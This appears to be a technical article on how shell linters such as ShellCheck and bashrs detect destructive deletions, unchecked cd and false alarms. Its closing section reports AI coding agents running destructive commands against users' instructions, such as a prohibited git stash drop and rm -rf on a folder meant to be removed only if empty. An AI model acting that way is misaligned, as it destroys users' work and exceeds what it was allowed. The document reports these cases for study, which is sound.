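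SC2312 concerns a different loss of information, a command whose exit status the shell discards. ShellCheck added it in 2021 under the option `-o check-extra-masked-returns`. ShellCheck's documentation uses a script that unpacks configuration files inside a chroot:

```
set -e
cd "$(get_chroot_dir)/etc"
tar xf "${config}"
```

If `get_chroot_dir` fails and prints nothing, the second line becomes `cd "/etc"`. That succeeds, so neither `set -e` nor `|| exit` stops the script, and `tar` overwrites the host system's configuration. Storing the output first, with `dir="$(get_chroot_dir)"` on its own line, and then using `$dir` in the `cd` fixes this. A plain assignment takes on the exit status of the command inside it, so `set -e` stops the script if `get_chroot_dir` fails. A separate test that `$dir` is an existing directory catches the case where the command reports success but prints nothing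 useful. Putting `local` or `export` in front of the assignment would hide the exit status again, and ShellCheck warns about this by default (SC2155).

SC2310, SC2311 and SC2312 all have severity "info", so `-S warning` hides them even when the user has enabled them. None of them detects a `set -e` that comes too late, and SC2310 concerns functions, so it doesn't cover the `cd` in braces shown earlier.

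A contributor to the NextGraph project proposed making its benchmark scripts exit whenever a command fails or a variable is undefined, partly to deal with SC2164 warnings. This improves simple scripts, but the setting that exits on failure, `set -e`, also removes the warning from any `cd` it doesn't protect. Janetakis's *Respecting the cd or exit Pattern Suggested by ShellCheck SC2164* recommends adding `|| exit` to most `cd` commands even with `set -e`. This is safer because an explicit `exit` inside `clean` would end the script even when `clean` is the condition of an `if`.

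### Other rules that bear on data loss

ShellCheck's *Sitemap*, an index of the program's messages, lists several hundred codes. Five more of them can prevent the loss of files, and all five are on by default:

| Code | Severity | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2154 | warning | the script uses a variable but never assigns it | `build=/srv/build; rm -r "$biuld/cache"` |
| SC2035 | info | an argument starts with a wildcard, so a matching name could start with a hyphen | `rm *` |
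| SC2038 | warning | `find` passes file names to `xargs` as plain text | `find . -name '*.tmp' \| xargs rm` |
| SC2094 | info | one pipeline reads and writes the same file | `sort notes.txt > notes.txt` |
| SC2216 | warning | a pipe sends data to a command that doesn't read any | `ls *.tmp \| rm` |

SC2154 helps catch misspelled variable names. In the example, the empty variable turns the path into `/cache`, which isn't on SC2115's list, so SC2154 warns but SC2115 doesn't. SC2154 skips names in capitals by default, but if the script assigns a very similar name, ShellCheck reports SC2153 at info level. For example, it would report `$BUILDDIR` in a script that sets `BUILD_DIR`.

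The rule for SC2154 compares two lists, the variables that the script reads and those that it assigns, without regard to order or branches. It therefore misses this:

```
if [ -d /srv/cache ]; then dir=/srv/cache; fi
rm -rf "$dir/tmp"
```

If `/srv/cache` doesn't exist and nothing else has set `dir`, the last line deletes `/tmp`. ShellCheck doesn't give SC2154 because it finds an assignment to `dir`, or SC2115 because `/tmp` isn't on that warning's list.

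SC2035 covers file names that `rm` treats as options. If a folder contains a file called `-r`, `rm *` deletes subfolders too. Writing `rm ./*` or `rm -- *` prevents this. The rule skips `echo`, `printf` and anything after `--`. It doesn't check which directory the script is in, so changing `rm -rf *` to `rm -rf ./*` removes the message, but the command can still delete the wrong files if an earlier `cd` fails.

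SC2038 also concerns splitting, because `xargs` splits its input at spaces as well as line breaks. A file called `thesis old.tmp` becomes two names, `thesis` and `old.tmp`, and `rm` may delete an unrelated file called `thesis`. The usual fix is to add `-print0` to `find` and `-0` to `xargs`, which separates the names unambiguously. In version 0.9.0, either option alone suppresses the warning, and any argument that starts with a hyphen and contains a zero counts as `-0`. `find . -mtime -30 | xargs rm` therefore passes because of `-30`. `find . | grep tmp | xargs rm` also passes, because the rule only applies when `xargs` comes directly after `find`.

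In the SC2094 example, the shell empties `notes.txt` when it opens the file for writing, before `sort` starts to read it. The file ends up empty, with no error message. Writing to a temporary file and renaming it afterwards avoids the problem.

SC2216 usually points to a harmless mistake. `rm` ignores piped input, so without file names as arguments it stops with an error. The mistake is dangerous when `rm` also has file names as arguments. Someone who writes `ls | grep old | rm *` may expect `grep` to limit the deletion to names that contain "old", but `rm` deletes every visible file in the folder.

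## What do other shell linters add?

ShellCheck doesn't warn about `sudo rm -rf /usr`, `rm -rf "$HOME"` or a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder. Most other linters don't either, because they check syntax, portability or layout. The main exception is bashrs, which warns about many `rm` commands that ShellCheck passes. However, it searches the text one line at a time, without using a syntax tree. The verdicts below come from the tools' documentation and source code, not from running them.

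### Syntax, portability and layout

Bash has a basic built-in check, `bash -n script.sh`, which parses a script without running it and reports syntax errors, such as a missing `fi`. The Steam and Bumblebee lines both pass because their syntax is correct.

checkbashisms looks for "bashisms" in scripts written for `/bin/sh`, which on many systems is a plainer shell than bash. Debian's *checkbashisms* defines a bashism roughly as a feature that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, doesn't require a shell to support. The two Steam lines use only standard features, so they are portable and would empty the disk in any of these shells. When a bashism does affect a deletion, the script often deletes too little. In bash, `rm -rf cache/{old,tmp}` removes two folders. A shell that doesn't expand braces looks for one folder with the odd name `{old,tmp}`, and `-f` hides the fact that it doesn't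 exist.

The cloud software project OpenStack maintains bashate, a style checker modelled on one for Python. Most of the 15 checks in OpenStack's *bashate* concern matters such as indentation, trailing spaces and lines longer than 79 columns. One passes on the errors from `bash -n`. Another, E042, can prevent a bad deletion, because it covers the same mistake as ShellCheck's SC2155:

```
set -e
clean() {
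  local dir="$(get_chroot_dir)"
  rm -rf "$dir/etc"
}
clean
```

If `get_chroot_dir` fails and prints nothing, `local` hides the failure from `set -e`, and `rm` deletes the host system's `/etc`.

### Shellharden and hadolint

Shellharden rewrites scripts to meet ShellCheck's recommendations, mainly by adding quotes. By default it prints the script and highlights the characters it would add or remove. With `--transform` it outputs the changed version. It would turn `rm -r $dir` in the photo script into `rm -r "$dir"`, which fixes the bug. ShellCheck can now add such quotes too, although it can't according to Shellharden's documentation.

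The documentation also warns against using `--transform` without reviewing the result, because some scripts rely on word splitting. If `opts` holds `-r -f`, then `rm $opts build` works, but `rm "$opts" build` passes both options as one argument and fails. Quoting doesn't protect against an empty variable like the one in the Steam script.

hadolint checks Dockerfiles, which are recipes for building container images. A container image is a packaged file system for running a program in isolation, and the `RUN` lines in the recipe are usually shell commands. hadolint parses the Dockerfile into a syntax tree of its own and uses ShellCheck for the `RUN` commands. According to Hackage's *hadolint*, a page in the main library of Haskell packages, version 2.15.1 from July 2026 uses ShellCheck 0.11. It therefore has the same `rm` rules, with the same gaps.

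ShellCheck misses the deletion in `RUN sudo rm -rf /usr` because of the `sudo`. Hadolint's own rule DL3004 partly makes up for this by reporting any `sudo` in a Dockerfile as an error. Once the user removes `sudo`, ShellCheck reports the deletion.

DL3003 recommends Docker's `WORKDIR` instruction instead of `cd`. `WORKDIR` creates the directory if it doesn't exist, so a missing directory can't cause the next command to run in the wrong place. A mistake is also less serious than in an ordinary script, because the commands normally act on the image being built, which the author can rebuild.

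### How bashrs decides

bashrs is mainly a program that translates code from the Rust language into shell scripts, but it includes a linter. bashrs' *Linter Rules Reference* counts at least 396 rules, of which 385 have ShellCheck's numbers. The code behind those numbers is bashrs' own, and a number doesn't always mean the same thing in both programs.

In ShellCheck, SC2114 means that a script deletes a system directory, such as `/usr`, written out in plain text. bashrs' *SC2114* searches each line with two regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sequences of characters. One pattern finds `rm -rf` followed by `/` at the end of the line, by `/*`, or by a slash and a variable, as in `/$var`. The rule reports these as errors. The other pattern needs three things in a row, and the rule reports a match as a warning:

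```
rm                       these two letters, anywhere in the line
-rf, -fr, -rfv ...       one group of options with two letters from r and f
"$dir" or "${dir}"       a variable alone inside double quotes
```

The warning recommends `"${dir:?}"`. According to the comments in the file, `rm -rf "$dir"` is dangerous because `dir` may be empty, but the command is harmless in that case. The comments also list `rm -rf "$dir/"*` as a good example because it "only deletes contents, not root". That command is the Steam line with a different variable name, and the pattern doesn't match it because there is a slash before the closing quotation mark.

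A second rule, bashrs' *BASH004*, does catch the Steam line. It splits each line at spaces and looks for the word `rm` followed by an option that contains both `r` and `f`. It then warns if any word after the options contains a dollar sign without `:?` or `:-`.

The table compares these two rules with ShellCheck's `rm` check. bashrs also has its own SC2115 and other rules, which may add warnings.

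| Command | ShellCheck | bashrs SC2114 | bashrs BASH004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | SC2115 | no | yes |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*` | no | yes | yes |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | no | yes | yes |
| `sudo rm -rf "$D/"*` | no | no | yes |
| `rm -r "$D/"*` | SC2115 | no | no |
| `rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | SC2114 | no | no |
| `rm -rf / && reboot` | SC2114 | no | no |
| `[ -n "$dir" ] && rm -rf "$dir"` | no | yes | yes |
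| `rm -rf build && echo "$msg"` | no | no | yes |
| `echo "never type rm -rf /"` | no | yes | no |

### What line matching catches

The second row is the rewritten Steam script, where the variable can be `/`. bashrs reports the line because it reports almost any unguarded variable after `rm -rf`, regardless of its value. Adding the recommended `:?` guard silences both rules but doesn't fix the bug.

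The same applies to `rm -rf "$HOME"`. The warning is useful if it makes the author recheck the command, but `rm -rf "${HOME:?}"` still deletes the home directory. A comment in the BASH004 code mentions exempting "known-safe" variables like `HOME`, but the code doesn't do so, which is fortunate here because the command still triggers the warning.

bashrs catches the `sudo` line because it doesn't need `rm` to be the first word of the command. It can even find an `rm` inside quoted text that another shell will run. In `ssh server 'rm -rf /'`, ShellCheck's `rm` check finds only an `ssh` command, but bashrs' SC2114 matches the text between the quotes and reports an error.

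### Where line matching goes wrong

The `echo` command in the last row only prints a message, but it gets the same "CRITICAL" error as a real `rm -rf /`. The regular expression matches that text whether it is a command or part of a message. A syntax tree distinguishes the two by recording `echo` as the command and the rest as its argument.

BASH004 also can't detect where a command ends. In `rm -rf build && echo "$msg"`, it treats every word after the options as something to delete, so it warns about `$msg`. Both rules also warn about the line with `[ -n "$dir" ]`, which deletes only if the variable isn't empty, even though comments in both source files recommend this kind of test.

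Small differences in how a command is written can make these linters miss dangerous commands. Both rules miss `rm -r "$D/"*` because it has no `-f`, and `rm -r -f "$D/"*` because neither option contains both letters. BASH004 does warn about `rm --force "$file"`, which can't delete a directory, because the word "force" contains an `r` and an `f`. bashrs' SC2114 misses `rm -rf / && reboot` because its pattern requires the line to end right after the slash, so even a single trailing space makes it miss `rm -rf /`.

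Splitting a command over two lines also defeats both rules:

```
rm -rf \
  "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The backslash makes the shell join the lines, and ShellCheck's parser joins them too, so SC2115 still applies. bashrs checks each line separately, so it doesn't connect the `rm` on the first line with the variable on the second.

For its variable pattern, bashrs' SC2114 skips any line that contains `:?`, even outside the variable's braces. A reminder to fix the problem is therefore enough to turn off the bashrs warning:

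```
rm -rf "$dir"    # add :? here
```

BASH004 still reports this line because it checks each word separately. Another rule, bashrs' SC2216, is meant to find data piped into `rm`. Its pattern is a vertical bar followed by `rm`, so it also matches `make || rm -rf build`, where `||` means "or else" and is not a pipe.

Because bashrs shares warning numbers with ShellCheck and accepts its comments for turning off warnings, one comment can turn off different warnings in both tools. Someone who adds `# shellcheck disable=SC2114` at the top of a script to stop bashrs from warning about `rm -rf "$tmpdir"` also turns off, for the whole file, ShellCheck's warning about deleting `/usr`.

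### bashrs on cd and on plain deletions

In its version of SC2164, bashrs looks for `cd` followed by a word and skips lines that contain `|| exit`, `|| return` or `&& `. This catches two scripts that ShellCheck misses, the one with `cd build || echo "no build folder"` and the one that puts `cd` and `rm` in braces. The rule also makes no exception for `set -e`, so it reports the `cd` inside the `clean` function that ShellCheck passes. On the other hand, it warns about this line, which is safe:

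```
cd build || { echo "no build folder"; exit 1; }
```

The rule doesn't always run, because the bashrs function that lints a file according to its path uses a fixed list of rules that omits SC2164. The list does include SC2103, which a comment describes as a check for `cd` without error handling. According to a note in the code, about 237 rules have yet to be added, so the total in the documentation overstates what this function checks.

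bashrs also comes closest to a warning about a destructive command with nothing wrong in its syntax. bashrs' *REL001* covers `rm -rf` without an error check, and its example is `rm -rf /var/cache/app`. By that description, it would also report `rm -rf /home/alice/thesis` and the Bumblebee line, but for a reason unrelated to the danger. The recommended fix prints a message and exits if the deletion fails. Alice's problem is that it succeeds.

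Another rule, IDEM003, recommends adding `-f` to any `rm` that lacks it, so that a script can run twice without an error about a missing file. But `-f` also removes the prompt that `rm` may give before deleting a write-protected file. Following this advice turns `rm -r "$D/"*` into `rm -rf "$D/"*`, which triggers BASH004.

An automated build may not stop for BASH004. According to the bashrs documentation, it is a warning, and only errors produce a failing exit status by default. Using `$RANDOM`, which gives a random number, is an error because bashrs requires scripts to give the same result every time.

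### Semgrep's shell rules

Semgrep searches code in many languages by matching patterns against a syntax tree. Monperrus (2026) argues in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that this matters even for a simple danger such as `curl ... | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Monperrus says that a text search for `| bash` fails in practice, whereas a pattern on the tree matches regardless of options, quoting or line breaks.

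Semgrep's public registry lists only eight rules for Bash. The ones it describes deal with unquoted variables, running downloaded code, changes to the shell's separator characters, and invisible characters that disguise code. None of those is about `rm` or a failed `cd`. The rule for unquoted variables exempts any name that starts with an underscore, so a script's author can mark intentional splitting by writing `$_files`. The rule *bash.lang.correctness.unquoted-expansion.unquoted-command-substitution-in-command* covers unquoted command output, as in `rm $(cat target.txt)`, but only at the "info" level.

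Users can also write their own rules. The registry's download rule covers only `curl` piped into `bash`, so Monperrus wrote one for `curl` or `wget` piped into any of ten shells, as part of a hook that checks an AI agent's commands. In a test of seven commands, the hook blocked all five dangerous ones and allowed both safe ones. Monperrus points out that saving the script to a file and then running it gets around the rule.

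None of the seven commands contained `sudo`. The rule requires the command after the pipe to be one of the ten shells, so it would probably miss `curl ... | sudo bash`, for much the same reason that ShellCheck misses `sudo rm`. The bashrs documentation lists the `sudo` form as an example for its own download rule, SEC008.

### PowerShell

PSScriptAnalyzer is Microsoft's linter for PowerShell, a shell with its own language. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer Rules* lists no rule for dangerous paths in `Remove-Item`, the PowerShell command for deleting files. For example, if `$dir` is empty, `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force "$dir\*"` starts deleting at the root of the current drive. The linter does discourage short names for commands, such as `rm` for `Remove-Item` on Windows, but that rule checks only the command's name.

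The closest rule, Microsoft's *UseShouldProcessForStateChangingFunctions*, covers how people write new commands. Functions whose names begin with verbs such as `Remove`, `Set` or `Stop` should support ShouldProcess, the mechanism behind the `-WhatIf` and `-Confirm` switches. Microsoft's *Remove-Item* lists both switches. `-WhatIf` shows what a command would do without running it, and `-Confirm` asks the user before the command runs. The rule encourages authors to offer a preview but doesn't check whether anyone uses it.

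### Tools and hazards compared

In the table, "well-formed deletion" means a command such as `rm -rf /home/alice/thesis`, which has no mistake in its syntax or quoting.

| Tool | Empty-variable deletion | Literal system path | Unquoted expansion | Unchecked `cd` | Well-formed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellCheck | yes, for listed paths | yes, for listed paths | yes | yes | no |
| hadolint | as ShellCheck | as ShellCheck | as ShellCheck | yes, and recommends `WORKDIR` | no |
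| bashrs | yes, for most unguarded variables after `rm -rf` | only `/` and `/*` | yes | yes, but the rule doesn't always run | only as a missing error check |
| Semgrep registry | none listed | none listed | yes | none listed | none listed |
| Shellharden | no | no | adds quotes | no | no |
| `bash -n` | no | no | no | no | no |
| checkbashisms | no | no | no | no | no |
| bashate | only if `local` hides a failure | no | no | no | no |
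| PSScriptAnalyzer | no | no | not applicable | no | only asks new functions to offer a preview |

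## How often are the warnings false alarms?

The false alarm rate depends on which of two definitions people use. Under the narrower one, a warning is a false alarm only if no input could cause the mistake it describes. The broader one also counts warnings about mistakes that could happen but never do when the code is actually run.

Take the command `rm -r $dir`, which has no quotes around the variable. ShellCheck reports SC2086 in all three of these situations:

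| How `dir` gets its value | "Can go wrong" | "Will do harm here" |
|---|---|---|
| `dir=$1`, and a user passes `/data/photos old` | justified | justified |
| `dir=$1`, and the only caller is a nightly job that passes `/srv/cache` | justified | false alarm |
| `dir=$(id -u)`, which prints only digits | false alarm | false alarm |

The user's script and the nightly job's script contain the same code, so a linter can't give them different verdicts.

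ShellCheck aims to find pitfalls in scripts that already work, which fits the "can go wrong" measure. But taken literally, that measure justifies almost any warning. Lazarek and colleagues point out that someone could start the Steam script in a way that makes it delete `/home`, and that warning about such cases would require warnings on most `rm` commands in practical use. Their analyser, SaSh, therefore looks for failures that can happen even under favourable conditions.

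The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of all warnings or of all safe code. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' commands before they run, measures it as a share of valid commands. A check of command options against each program's help text wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 7% when it skipped an ambiguous kind of option. A syntax check with `bash -n` flagged none, because it tests exactly the property that defines a malformed command, but no such exact test exists for dangerous commands.

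### Warnings that remain after the repair

The most direct evidence comes from the benchmark by Lazarek and colleagues, who ran ShellCheck 0.11.0 on scripts with 116 documented bugs and again on the repaired versions. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of the bugs. For 7 of those 42 (17%), it still gave the warning after the repair, when it was a false alarm.

The comparison covers only warnings related to the documented bugs, so it doesn't show what share of all ShellCheck warnings are false. The researchers also turned on every optional check, so some of the seven warnings may come from rules that are off by default.

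One script has a large effect on the false alarm rate. Eighteen of the 42 flagged bugs come from a MongoDB backup script whose developers started comments with `//` instead of `#`. Correcting the symbol turns those lines into real comments, so the related warnings presumably disappeared. If they did, all seven false alarms came from the other 24 bugs, a rate of 29%.

By another count, ShellCheck was silent about 109 of the 116 repaired bugs, including 74 that it had not warned about even before the repair. A linter with no rules would score 116 out of 116 on this count, because it would never give a warning.

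The Steam script is one of the seven. This version adds a test for an empty variable:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
...
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

The test prevents the original disaster:

```
               STEAMROOT     test     rm
cd succeeds    /opt/steam    true     empties /opt/steam
cd fails       (empty)       false    never runs
```

ShellCheck still reports SC2115 because its `rm` check ignores the `if`. It gives the same warning for the broken and the repaired script, so the author can't use it to confirm the repair worked. ShellCheck's page on SC2115 doesn't mention this case and lists only "None" under "Exceptions".

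The author can remove the warning by writing `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which gives the same protection as the `if`, or by adding a `disable=SC2115` comment. Using `:?` is safer because it still protects the script if someone later deletes the `if`, whereas the comment would hide a warning that is then justified.

The repaired script could still delete from the root directory, although Lazarek and colleagues write that it never will in any environment. If someone put the script in the root directory and started it there as `./update.sh`, `cd .` would succeed, `STEAMROOT` would be `/`, and the test would allow the deletion. Using `:?` wouldn't prevent this either. Nobody is likely to install Steam there, but even this "obviously safe" repair is safe only for reasonable inputs.

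ShellCheck could avoid some of these false alarms by using its data-flow engine for SC2115, as it does for SC2086. It could then skip variables with a known, non-empty value, such as `D=/srv/cache`, and offer the stricter warning as an option. The repaired Steam script is harder to recognize as safe because its safety depends on a test rather than a fixed value.

### A million scripts from GitHub

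*Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of ShellCheck's warnings, collected 1,352,768 different Bash scripts from 516,659 public GitHub repositories, plus 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell repositories with the most stars. It ran ShellCheck on the latest version of each script and counted everything except style messages. ShellCheck reported at least one issue in 80.9% of the scripts in the general collection and 53.5% of those from popular repositories.

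The table combines the five most frequent warnings from each collection:

| Warning | Subject | General | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2164 | unchecked `cd` | 21.5% | 8.1% |
| SC2046 | unquoted command output | 20.9% | 9.5% |
| SC2162 | `read` without `-r`, which mangles backslashes | 12% | not in top five |
| SC2155 | declaration that hides a failure | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| SC2068 | unquoted array | 6% | 2.6% |
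| SC2128 | array used without an index | not in top five | 3.2% |

SC2086 is oddly missing from both lists, although its severity is "info", which the study counted, and it is the paper's example of a ShellCheck report. Even if no script had two of the top five warnings in the general collection, those warnings would cover only 69.1% of scripts, so they can't account for the 80.9%. The ranking may therefore understate how common quoting warnings are.

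About 38% of the scripts in the general collection use `cd`, and roughly half of those trigger SC2164. Most of the flagged `cd` commands probably succeed every time. The warnings are still mostly right by the "can go wrong" measure, because a directory can always disappear.

None of these percentages is a false-alarm rate, because Dong and colleagues didn't judge whether individual warnings were correct. They treated ShellCheck as a "reliable ground truth" for script quality and concluded that Bash scripts are error-prone, which they would have concluded even if many of the warnings were false alarms.

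To study actual bugs, the researchers separately picked 200 commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug", half of them from five large projects. Three researchers inspected each change. They found 57 bugs caused by misuse of Bash or its utilities, 122 errors in the logic of the application and 3 syntax errors. Another 32 changes were not fixes to Bash scripts.

For the 57 Bash bugs, they named five common themes and discussed whether ShellCheck could have helped:

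| Theme | Bugs | Could ShellCheck catch them? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 9 | mostly, if quotes were missing; less often if the author used the wrong kind |
| Files and directories | 8 | no, as most involved a missing file or folder |
| Command options | 6 | very few |
| Permissions | 6 | no |
| Error handling | 6 | only for certain commands, such as `cd` |

Quoting and error handling are common themes among both the warnings and the bugs, so these rules target mistakes people really make. But the two themes account for only 15 of the 57 bugs. The study can't give a false-alarm rate because it didn't track how many warnings led to a bug. It also covers only bugs that someone noticed and fixed.

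### Tests and developers as judges

Functional tests are one way to check whether a warning matters. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, trained a language model to write Bash code, partly by rewarding it for code that passes ShellCheck. They then gave it 179 tasks that each required a multi-line script. According to their percentages, 170 scripts passed the syntax check, and ShellCheck warned about 28 of those.

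If the combined score counts scripts that passed every check, the published rates also imply that all 28 scripts with warnings passed their functional tests. Of the 142 scripts with valid syntax and no warnings, 131 passed everything, so the other 11 failed their functional tests. Only 11 scripts failed those tests in total, so none of the scripts with warnings did.

If a warning is correct only when the script does harm in the tests, every one of these warnings was a false alarm. The tests may not have been very demanding, though, because the nine scripts that failed the syntax check also passed them. A test that uses an ordinary path won't expose a bug that appears only when the path contains a space.

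Among 773 single-line commands, by contrast, those with a warning were more likely to fail their tests. Of the 31 commands with a warning, 8 failed (26%), compared with 46 of the 742 without one (6%). However, 31 is a small sample, and the model had been trained to avoid warnings.

Developers' reactions are another possible measure, but they reflect both whether a warning is correct and whether developers care about it. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of other code analysers, identified 27 real bugs among its 60 top-ranked warnings. The developers of xrdp, a remote-desktop program, confirmed two warnings about stored values that the program never used, but said such warnings didn't matter. The study found that this attitude leads to real bugs being labelled as false alarms.

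*Fixing Dockerfile Smells* (Rosa, Scalabrino and Oliveto, 2022) describes a plan to send automatic fixes for eight common hadolint warnings to Dockerfile maintainers and measure acceptance. All eight warnings came from the Docker rules and none from ShellCheck. The closest to this topic was DL3003, which recommends `WORKDIR` instead of `cd`. The plan also included a manual check of 1,000 changes after which a warning had disappeared, because deleting the line also removes the warning.

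No published study appears to measure false alarms separately for SC2114, SC2115 or SC2164, or to report how often maintainers accept or suppress ShellCheck's warnings in general. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that makers of code analysers publish a false-alarm rate for each rule, so that users can turn off noisy rules that aren't critical to their projects.

SC2164's false alarm rate would depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Almost any `cd` can fail, but the harm depends on the next command, which the rule doesn't check. It gives the same warning for `cd build; rm -rf *` as for `cd build; ls`, which at worst lists the wrong folder.

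### Add the guard or silence the warning?

Maintainers often have to decide what to do about a warning that they believe is false. In March 2017, Nikula (2017), in *[PATCH 0/8] dim*, proposed changes to a script called `dim`, which Intel's graphics developers use to manage branches of Linux code. A newer version of ShellCheck had produced more warnings than before, including SC2115. The patch for that warning changed two deletions:

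```
before    rm $(rr_cache_dir)/* -Rf
after     rerere=$(rr_cache_dir)
          rm -Rf ${rerere:?}/*

before    rm -R $DIM_PREFIX/$branch
after     rm -R ${DIM_PREFIX:?}/$branch
```

Daniel Vetter, another Intel developer, objected that `dim` would "fail all over the place" if these values were ever unset, and leaned towards silencing the warning. Nikula agreed that the script already checked for an empty `DIM_PREFIX` at the top, but preferred to be safe because `rm -Rf /*` was "such a huge failure mode". Vetter still felt the guards were noise, but accepted the patch because a later command might take its path from a user.

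The objection is strong for `DIM_PREFIX`, which the script had already checked. It is weaker for `$(rr_cache_dir)`, because a function can fail and print nothing even if the script's settings are correct.

A colleague, Weinehall (2017), in *[PATCH 5/8] dim*, suggested a different remedy, the `--preserve-root` option of `rm`, which blocks the deletion of `/` and is probably on by default. Nikula replied that it doesn't help with `rm -rf /*`, because `rm` receives the expanded list of directories instead of `/`.

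The Tor Project got the same warning in Arti, its Rust version of the Tor software, for a test-coverage script that deleted `"$COVERAGE_BASEDIR/$output"`. Mathewson, in *with_coverage*, wrote that the disaster "shouldn't actually be possible in this case" but added the guard anyway, to "avoid being the people who accidentally remove somebody's filesystem".

Mathewson's version is also more thorough than the one for `dim`:

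```
Arti    rm -r "${COVERAGE_BASEDIR:?}/${output:?}"
dim     rm -R ${DIM_PREFIX:?}/$branch
```

If `branch` is empty, the `dim` command deletes everything in the `DIM_PREFIX` folder, unless an earlier check stops it. ShellCheck gives no SC2115 warning about this, because a single `:?` exempts the whole argument. In Arti, the script stops if either variable is empty.

For recursive deletion, I think adding a guard is better than silencing a false alarm. The guard adds only four characters to a variable and still works if someone later removes the check at the top of the script. The argument for silencing the warning is that needless guards clutter a script and can suggest that a value might really be empty. The case for a guard is much weaker when the warning is about a mistake that does little damage.

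### Warnings that projects turn off

Before the 2017 patches, the `dim` project's settings excluded 11 ShellCheck codes. Nikula's patches reduced the list to seven, but SC2086 and SC2046, the two main quoting warnings, stayed on it. That is why the new deletion commands have guards but no quotes. If `DIM_PREFIX` contained a space, `rm` could still delete the wrong folder, and the project's ShellCheck run wouldn't report the missing quotes.

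In August 2017, Nikula (2017), in *[maintainer-tools PATCH 0/4] dim*, told colleagues not to push changes to `dim` until they passed the project's automated check. Under such a rule, even a false alarm requires action. Nikula changed the code in response to SC2153, which warns about a possible misspelled variable, and described the fix as "a bit artificial". SC2209 warns about an assignment that stores a command's name when the author may have wanted its output. Vetter, in *dim+qf*, found that warning "fairly reasonable" and changed the code to satisfy it.

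Adding quotes can break a script that relies on an empty variable disappearing, as in this example from Code Climate's copy of the SC2086 documentation:

```
debug=""
[[ $1 == "--trace-commands" ]] && debug="-x"
bash $debug script
```

Normally `debug` is empty and bash runs `script`. If the variable were quoted, bash would receive an empty argument and try to run a file with no name. Making `debug` an array avoids both the error and the warning.

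Other false alarms arise because ShellCheck receives only part of the program. actionlint checks the files that define automated jobs on GitHub and passes the shell commands in them to ShellCheck. Its source file *rule shellcheck* turns off five codes for all users. Before running ShellCheck, actionlint replaces GitHub's placeholders with underscores, so a real comparison can look like one between two fixed pieces of text. This causes false alarms from SC2050 and SC2157, which report conditions whose result never changes.

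SC2154, another of the five, warns about variables that a script uses but never assigns. A job can set variables in a separate `env:` section, which ShellCheck doesn't receive, so the warning would often be wrong. Turning it off also hides real spelling mistakes, such as `$biuld` in `rm -r "$biuld/cache"`.

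## Why do linters say so little about one-liners?

A one-liner is a short command that a person or an AI agent runs immediately instead of saving in a script. Linters are poorly suited to one-liners because many destructive ones are correct shell code, with no mistake to report. What a one-liner does also depends on the session it runs in, including the current directory and any variables that earlier commands set, but the linter receives only the command.

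The ShellCheck verdicts below again come from reading its rules, not from running it.

### Destructive commands with nothing wrong in them

ShellCheck has no complaint about the content of any of these commands:

```
git reset --hard origin/main
dd if=ubuntu.iso of=/dev/sda
rm -rf ~/projects/client
```

The first returns a project's files to a saved version and discards any uncommitted changes to them. The second copies an installation image onto a disk. If the USB stick is `/dev/sdb` and the computer's main disk is `/dev/sda`, one wrong letter overwrites the main disk. The third is fine if the client's project is over and the files are backed up, but it deletes the wrong files if the user meant `client-old`. In each case the same text could be what the user wants or a mistake, so a rule could only warn about every use of the command.

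*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `git reset --hard origin/main` and destroyed two days of uncommitted work. In another, it ran `git stash drop`, which the project's instructions prohibited, and deleted three days of stashed work.

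A third user asked Claude to remove a folder only if it was empty. Claude used `rm -rf`, which deleted the only copies of the files inside. `rmdir` would have left the folder intact because it removes only empty folders, but a linter can't determine which command is appropriate without the user's request. In a fourth case, an agent used valid commands to copy 110 legal documents from iCloud and then delete the originals, but the copies were 0-byte placeholders, so the documents were lost.

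Zhong and colleagues also sorted the reports by cause. They found 130 in which the model took a wrong action, and some of these fall into more than one group:

| What the model got wrong | Reports |
|---|---|
| the goal, such as deleting files instead of archiving them | 76 |
| the scope, such as deleting all the code instead of only its own files | 50 |
| the use of a tool, such as bad quoting | 27 |

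Only the last group, 9% of the 290 reports, resembles what a shell linter looks for. People probably report dramatic losses more often than minor ones, so this group's share of all agent mistakes could be quite different.

### What the linter doesn't receive

Anthropic's *bash tool*, a documentation page for developers, recommends keeping one shell session open so that variables and the working directory carry over between commands. A person's terminal works the same way. Suppose someone issues three commands in a session, and a linter checks each one separately:

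| Command | Checked alone | Checked as part of one script |
|---|---|---|
| `build=/srv/site/build` | SC2034, the variable appears unused | no warning |
| `cd "$build"` | SC2154, the script never assigns the variable; SC2164, unchecked `cd` | SC2164 |
| `rm -rf *` | SC2035, a bare wildcard | SC2035 |

Checking the commands separately adds two false alarms, one where a variable is set and one where it is used. SC2154 also no longer helps find misspelled variable names, because in a one-liner it flags the correct `$build` as well as the misspelled `$biuld`.

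ShellCheck also reports SC2148 for each command, because none of them starts with a shebang to name the shell. The option `-S error` hides the two `rm` rules but not SC2148, which has the severity "error". With that option, ShellCheck would report the missing shebang in `rm -rf /usr` but not the deletion. Specifying the shell with `-s bash` removes SC2148.

SC2164 is less useful in a session too. A person or agent who runs `cd "$build"` as a separate command sees any error before issuing the next one. The usual remedy, `|| exit`, would also close the terminal or end the agent's session. `cd "$build" && rm -rf *` works better because it skips the deletion if `cd` fails and leaves the session open.

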